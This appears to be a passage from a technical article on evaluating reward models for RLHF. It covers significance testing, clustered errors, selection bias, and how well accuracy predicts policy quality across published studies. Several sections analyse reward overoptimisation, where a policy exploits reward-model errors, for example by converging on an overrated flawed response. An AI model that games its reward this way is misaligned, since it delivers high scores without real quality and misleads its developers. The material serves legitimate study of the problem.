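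Suppose there are 1,000 independent held-out pairs and checkpoints A and B disagree on 250. With clean labels, B is right on 150 of these and A on 100, so B leads by 5.0 points, with a 95% interval of ±3.1. With ordinary labels, a fifth of the 250 labels are wrong, so B appears to be right on 140 and A on 110, a lead of 3.0 ± 3.1 points. The interval stays about as wide because label errors don't change how many pairs the checkpoints disagree on. The developer would need about 2.8 times as many pairs with ordinary labels to detect the difference equally well.

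This also means the panel needs fewer clean labels to compare A with B. It only has to relabel the 250 pairs on which the two checkpoints disagree, since the other 750 don't affect the lead. It would still have to label a random sample of all the pairs to estimate either checkpoint's accuracy.

Suppose the benchmark has 2,000 independent pairs and the checkpoints disagree on 200, with A right on 110 and B on 90. A leads by 1.0 ± 1.4 points, so the benchmark gives little reason to prefer either checkpoint.

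On-policy sets often contain several pairs from each prompt, and B may be better on all of them or on none. The standard error then has to treat each prompt as a cluster. Miller gives a formula that is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}\big(d_i - \bar d\,\big)\Big)^2},$$

where $n$ is the total number of pairs, $\bar d$ is the average difference and $c$ runs over the prompts. If B alone is right on all four pairs from a prompt, the inner sum is close to 4, and its square adds about 16. Four independent pairs would add about 4. If B wins two of the four and A wins the other two, the prompt adds almost nothing.

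Suppose the on-policy set has five pairs from each of 200 prompts, and B's lead is again 5 points with 250 disagreements. If the differences within a prompt are correlated at 0.3, the interval widens from ±3.1 to ±4.6 points, so B's lead is only just significant.

Clustering greatly increases the standard error on some tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. True standard errors would then be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

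A paired test on two checkpoints can't show whether stopping early is better in general, because a training run with a different random seed might give the opposite result. *A Calibrated Instrument* compares two samples from the same model as a check, since a sound test should seldom find a difference between them. The developer could similarly train several reward models with the same settings and see how much their accuracies vary. If they often differ by five points, B's lead is weak evidence about when to stop the next run.

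With many checkpoints, some differences will look significant by chance. Ten checkpoints give 45 comparisons, and if all ten were equally accurate, about two comparisons would still pass a 5% significance test on average. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing evaluations, includes Holm's correction for this. With 45 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/45, or about 0.001, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. The correction counts every comparison, even if the developer reports only the most impressive ones.

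### Separate pairs for choosing and for reporting

When a developer picks the highest-scoring of several checkpoints, its score overstates its accuracy on average, as happens when picking the best of several models on a benchmark. The overstatement is smaller for checkpoints from one training run because they make many of the same mistakes. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer scores them on 1,000 independent pairs. If their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best score will be about 1.0 percentage point too high on average.

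The developer should therefore choose a checkpoint using one set and report its accuracy on another that shares no prompts with the first. Relabelling the first set isn't enough. If B won partly because the held-out set happened to contain pairs that suited it, those pairs remain after the panel corrects their labels. In the invented example, a developer who chose B for its 85% accuracy on the clean held-out pairs should expect slightly lower accuracy on new pairs.

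Choosing the learning rate, the number of epochs or the share of labels to filter out has the same effect as choosing a checkpoint. The team can make these choices using part of each round's new pairs, and measure accuracy on the fixed reference set only after it has chosen a reward model. If it chooses by on-policy accuracy, it can split the policy's prompts into two groups before labelling, then use one group to choose the checkpoint and the other to measure its accuracy.

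## Whether accuracy predicts the policy that results

A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. Published correlations between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy range from 0.87 to below zero. The correlation depends on how developers use the scores and on which reward models are in the comparison.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Overfitting and overoptimisation happen at different stages. A reward model overfits while it trains, by memorising labels that don't help it rank new pairs. Overoptimisation starts later, when the reward model no longer changes and a policy trains on its scores. The scores keep rising, but true quality levels off or falls.

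Comparing training accuracy with held-out accuracy lets a developer detect overfitting but not overoptimisation, because neither set contains the responses that the policy will write later. Even a reward model that never overfitted is wrong about some responses, and training the policy against it can push the policy towards those responses.

### How selection concentrates errors

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use a simple model of this process. A response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and its average error over all responses is zero.

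The highest-scored responses have positive error on average, because a response can get a high score by being good or by being overrated by the reward model. In this example the two contribute equally on average, so with best-of-100 sampling, where the winning response has an average score of 3.55, half of that score is error.

In general, if quality has standard deviation $q$ and the error has standard deviation $s$, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is $q^2/(q^2+s^2)$. Wen and colleagues relate this share to accuracy numerically, but rearranging the arctan formula from the section on on-policy accuracy gives it exactly. For an accuracy of $a$,

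$$\frac{q^2}{q^2+s^2} = \sin^2\!\big(180^\circ \times (a - \tfrac12)\big).$$

The share is 21% at an accuracy of 65%, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%. If errors always followed this pattern, developers could use accuracy to calculate exactly how much to discount a high score. True quality would also never fall, because a higher score would always mean higher expected quality.

A policy's quality can fall when the reward model's largest errors are at the top of its score range. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and the reward model scores these responses above all others but ranks every other pair correctly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain a flawed response, so the model's accuracy is 99.8%. Suppose also that the flawed responses have a quality of −5, while the others have an average quality of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

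| Responses sampled | Chance that the winner is flawed | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |

When choosing among 1,000 samples, a reward model with 99.8% accuracy does far worse than random choice, while the one with 75% accuracy still improves quality. A test set of 1,000 pairs would include only about two with a flawed response, so the developer could easily miss the problem. Reinforcement learning can concentrate errors in the same way, by making overrated responses more likely at each step.

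### Low error without low regret

Regret measures how much a policy loses because it trained on an imperfect reward. Wen and colleagues define it as

$$\text{regret} = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average true reward, and $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest averages that any policy could reach while staying equally close to the starting policy. The best such policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1.

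*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that low training error does not guarantee low regret. A prompt with three possible responses is enough to illustrate why.

| Response | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.95% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 49.95% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model's average error on the training data is only 0.001, because it is wrong only about C. But a policy that fully maximises the learned reward always writes C. The policy's true reward is 0 and, with no limit on how far it may move, its regret is 1. Making C rarer in the training data brings the training error as close to zero as we like without changing the regret. So for any error level above zero, there is a training distribution on which a reward model meets that level and still produces the worst possible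 policy.

A reward model's average error limits how much reward the policy can lose if the training distribution is fixed and covers every response. Suppose each response has a probability of at least $p$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$. Then no single score can be off by more than $\varepsilon/p$, so the response with the highest learned reward is at most $2\varepsilon/p$ worse than the best one. With $p = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the policy loses at most 0.02. For language, this bound is too large to be useful. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so $p$ is practically zero.

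A penalty for drifting from the starting policy can help. If the starting policy produces the three responses as often as they occur in the training data, a penalty constant of 0.1 keeps C at about 0.5% of the final policy's responses. With a constant of 0.01, C rises to 98%. The developer can't tell from the training error which constant is strong enough, because that also depends on how much the reward model overrates C.

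### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

The early experiments used reward models and policies that are now dated, but their designs explain much of the later disagreement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to simulate human preferences. They trained much smaller reward models on its labels for five epochs, using 46,000 prompts, and in one version flipped 25% of the labels. They then used these smaller models for best-of-N sampling and for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters.

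Their remedy for overoptimisation relies on different reward models making different errors. They trained five models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. With 25% of labels flipped, the plain average still led to overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling, because one model's very high score can raise the average. The other two methods prevented it. In PPO, those two methods also needed a small drift penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

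The reward models' validation accuracies were between 60% and 75%. Members of one ensemble differed only in their seeds, so their accuracies were presumably close. But during PPO with the plain average of their scores, the variance between those scores grew almost threefold without label noise and about 2.5-fold with it, because the policy moved towards responses on which the models disagreed. Accuracy on a validation set collected before PPO can't reflect this change.

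Wen and colleagues directly tested whether accuracy predicts policy quality. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model then served as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 combinations. They compared accuracy on RewardBench with the share of the achievable gain in gold reward that each policy obtained.

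The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, though many researchers would call 0.75 strong. They stress that policies could differ considerably even when their reward models had similar accuracy. Their design probably favours accuracy as a predictor, because models that differ only in their flip rates tend to be better or worse at everything, while the models a developer chooses between may have quite different strengths.

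The correlation also depended on how they measured accuracy:

- **Responses.** Testing on responses from the policy's own starting model changed the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. On-policy pairs therefore had no consistent advantage, perhaps because flipped labels damage a model's judgment of everyone's responses.
- **Prompts.** For best-of-N on maths prompts, accuracy on maths had a correlation of 0.61 with the result, while accuracy on other subjects had at most 0.34. For PPO, even maths accuracy had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on maths.
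- **Responses per prompt.** Ranking five responses instead of two raised the correlation by two or three points in a hundred, which is within the margin of error.
- **Calibration.** Calibration error had almost no relationship with policy quality, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

Frick and colleagues used human votes instead of a gold reward. They had nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores rate the same responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model's highest-scored response became the chosen one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They trained a policy with DPO on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the policies, casting 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

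The best policy scored 1216 on the Arena scale and the model before training scored 1178, so the policy would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model before training, but the differences were within the margin of error. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies.

Of the measures Frick and colleagues tried, accuracy on individual human votes best predicted the results. They reported an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the results. The correlation was 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. Agreement with the human ranking of the 20 language models had almost no correlation with the results.

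These findings show that a poor choice of pairs can make accuracy misleading, but they are imprecise. With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers compared many measures on the same nine results, so part of the best measure's lead may be due to chance. Both the test pairs and the final votes came from Chatbot Arena, so a reward model that had learned which style the site's visitors prefer would do well on both. When the researchers adjusted the results for style, the correlations for human votes fell slightly.

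*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. The researchers trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. They used separate reward models to judge relevance, factuality and completeness, and saved each one at many points in training. The saved relevance models ranged in accuracy from 49% to 69%.

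The paradox has several possible explanations. Reward models from later in training differ in the size and spread of their scores as well as in accuracy, and score size and spread also affect PPO. The researchers suggest that more varied rewards encourage a policy to explore, but the best reward model for factuality gave less varied rewards than the most accurate one. The evaluation is also doubtful, because the finished policies were scored by other reward models whose accuracies were only 70% to 78%, about the same as the best reward models used in training. A policy could therefore look better because the scoring models' errors favored it.

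### Reward variance

In 2025, Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still improve the policy only slowly. Policy gradient methods, such as PPO, make responses more likely if they score above the policy's average and less likely if they score below it. If the responses the policy is likely to write all have nearly the same score, each update changes the policy very little.

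Consider a policy that writes response A with probability $p$ and response B otherwise. The gradient of its average reward with respect to the log-odds of A is

$$p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B).$$

With $p = 0.5$, the gradient is 0.25 if A scores 1 point more than B and 0.0025 if A scores 0.01 points more. Accuracy is 100% in both cases, but the policy initially learns 100 times as slowly in the second case.

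Razin and colleagues measure this separation by reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared reward margin between two independent responses. Their theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

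Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. It assumes exact gradients and very small learning steps, but the researchers also tested the idea with ordinary training.

Multiplying every score by 10 raises the variance 100-fold without adding information, so developers have to put reward models on a common scale before comparing their variance. Even then, a reward model's scores can vary little over a particular policy's responses. For example, a reward model might score garbled text at −1 and every fluent response between 0.90 and 0.91. Its scores vary widely over all text but hardly at all over the responses of a fluent policy. Because the variance depends on the policy's responses, the same reward model can be good for training one policy and bad for training another.

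A policy can even improve faster with an inaccurate reward model than with a perfectly accurate one. Suppose the reward model gives one very good response a high score and ranks all the others in the wrong order. Its accuracy is close to zero if there are many responses, but it pushes the policy towards the good one.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the five reward models from their comparison of on-policy and off-policy training data. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the gold reward's scores while keeping the scores in the same order. It had 100% accuracy but the lowest variance of the six. The table shows how each property correlated with the gain in true reward after one epoch of reinforcement learning.

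| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.28 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

These figures don't show that accuracy is harmful, because the sample is tiny and the artificial model strongly influences them. The paper also gives rank correlations, and only one order of results fits them all. The model trained with 50% on-policy prompts came first, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%. The artificial model came fifth, and the model trained with no on-policy pairs came last.

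Without the artificial model, on-policy accuracy and reward variance rank the other five models in the same order, so both have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gain in true reward. Off-policy accuracy has a correlation of −0.3. The negative figure for on-policy accuracy therefore depends on including a model that a developer would have to build deliberately. Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship varies with the choice of reward models. Their main point still holds, because the artificial model had perfect accuracy and did worse than four imperfect models.

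In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model with high variance raised the true reward faster than training on the gold reward, but with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

A second experiment used four public reward models with several policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward didn't rise correspondingly. The best reward model differed from policy to policy and was not always the most accurate.

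### Best-of-N sampling and PPO on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results from both uses of a reward model. For best-of-N sampling, they generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills, and had 113 reward models each pick one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Scores on the benchmark's Factuality domain predicted the results best, and scores on its Math domain were especially useful for predicting maths and coding results.

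Seventeen PPO runs each used a different reward model to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. Very low benchmark scores predicted worse results, but the reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced similar policies. These were about as good as a comparable model trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3. This result holds for reward models that started from the same line of models as the policy and were trained on similar prompts.

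Reward models from a different line did much worse, even when their benchmark scores were among the highest. This included close relatives, such as a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares its base model with Tulu 3 but went through different later training. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained only on Skywork data and PPO used Tulu prompts. Lowering the drift penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap for reward models from other lines.

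Malik and colleagues describe this as an effect of "on-policy" and "off-policy" reward models. Their terms refer to the origin of the reward model and its training prompts, not to whether the policy wrote the responses used to measure accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether reward models from other lines ranked the policy's responses less accurately. Low reward variance could be another cause. Testing this would require measuring accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own responses for the same 17 reward models.

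Best-of-N sampling is probably easier to predict because it uses only the order of the scores and leaves the policy unchanged. Choosing among 16 responses is also mild selection. The distance between the resulting responses and the original policy, measured by KL divergence, is at most

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

or 1.8 for $N = 16$. Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500 responses, for a distance of 8.4, where rare errors have many more chances to win. The correlation of 0.87 may not hold under such strong selection.

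### Measures proposed to replace accuracy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that accuracy predicts policy quality poorly because it counts every wrong ranking equally. The paper, which Razin co-authored, builds its theory on the work on reward variance and divides reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial.

An error is usually benign if the misscored response still scores below the policy's average, because training still makes that response less likely. It is also benign if the policy almost never writes the response. An error can even be beneficial when the reward model underrates a mediocre response that would otherwise slow training.

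Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.62. In the simplest version of the theory, each response's logit, the number that determines its probability, grows at a rate of

$$\text{probability} \times (\text{reward} - \text{average reward}).$$

The rate is 0.016 for the excellent response and 0.284 for the mediocre one, so the policy first learns to write the mediocre one. As it does so, the average approaches 0.8 and the excellent response gains little from its higher reward. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the rates become 0.020 and −0.004, and the policy moves directly towards the excellent response. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre response can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the excellent one is rare enough.

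A similar effect appeared when Qwen3-1.7B was trained to follow two instructions at once. If the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. This didn't happen with every pair, and partial credit sometimes worked better.

Harm-aware accuracy applies the theory to preference pairs. For a pair with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, it counts a success if

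$$r(x,y^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\big\},$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of the policy's own responses to the prompt. If the chosen response scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.3 and the policy's average is 0.5, ordinary accuracy counts an error and harm-aware accuracy does not. This creates a loophole. A reward model that gives every response in the test set a score below the policy's average gets 100%, however badly it ranks them.

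Shang and colleagues compared the two measures by training four language models with 13 reward models each, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in gold reward, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the possible gain. But its correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.4 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the evidence for any predictive value is weak. Giving more weight to response pairs the policy was likely to generate didn't consistently help.

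*R-Align* (2026) proposes a different measure for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The measure checks the reasoning as well as the verdict, so a model gets less credit for choosing the right response for a bad reason. On the preference dataset HelpSteer3, this score correlated at 0.947 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for ordinary label accuracy.

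Part of this difference may arise because the reward models in the comparison all had label accuracies between 73% and 76%. On 1,000 pairs, sampling error alone would be nearly three points either way, so accuracy could hardly have ranked such similar models reliably. Checking the reasoning may separate them better, but the comparison doesn't show that label accuracy would fail among models whose accuracies ranged from 55% to 85%. This check also can't be applied to ordinary reward models, which output only a score.

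Other proposals change the test conditions. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measures a reward model's robustness to realistic perturbations and calculates a "suitability risk". This risk had a rank correlation of −0.881 with the performance of the trained policies under perturbed conditions. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models fit individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks do. Both results suggest that a test predicts best when it resembles the intended use. Neither measure has yet been tested as broadly as in Malik and colleagues' comparison of 113 reward models.

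### The case for keeping accuracy

Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. If it orders every pair of responses correctly, the response it scores highest is also the best one. This guarantee requires perfect accuracy on the policy's own responses, and the example with one flawed response in 1,000 shows that 99.8% accuracy is not enough under strong selection. When N is small, improving accuracy is still a sensible aim, and the correlation of 0.87 supports it.

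Accuracy also helps rule out bad reward models for reinforcement learning. Low-scoring models did worse in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, and RM-Gemma-2B had high reward variance but was too inaccurate for that variance to help much. Many of the weakest correlations between accuracy and policy performance come from comparisons among models already selected for high accuracy. Frick and colleagues, for instance, chose only reward models with high RewardBench scores.

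The alternatives also have drawbacks. A developer can calculate reward variance without labels, from a few sampled responses per prompt, but a reward model that gives random scores can have high variance. Harm-aware accuracy requires the same preference labels as ordinary accuracy, plus samples from the policy.

A developer choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning can use accuracy to make a shortlist, preferably accuracy measured on the policy's own responses to the training prompts. The developer can then check that each model on the list gives those responses clearly different scores, and compare the remaining candidates in short training runs, with people or a checking program judging the resulting policies. These runs should continue long enough to show whether quality starts to fall, since the reward model that produces the fastest early gains may also be the first to make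 the policy worse.
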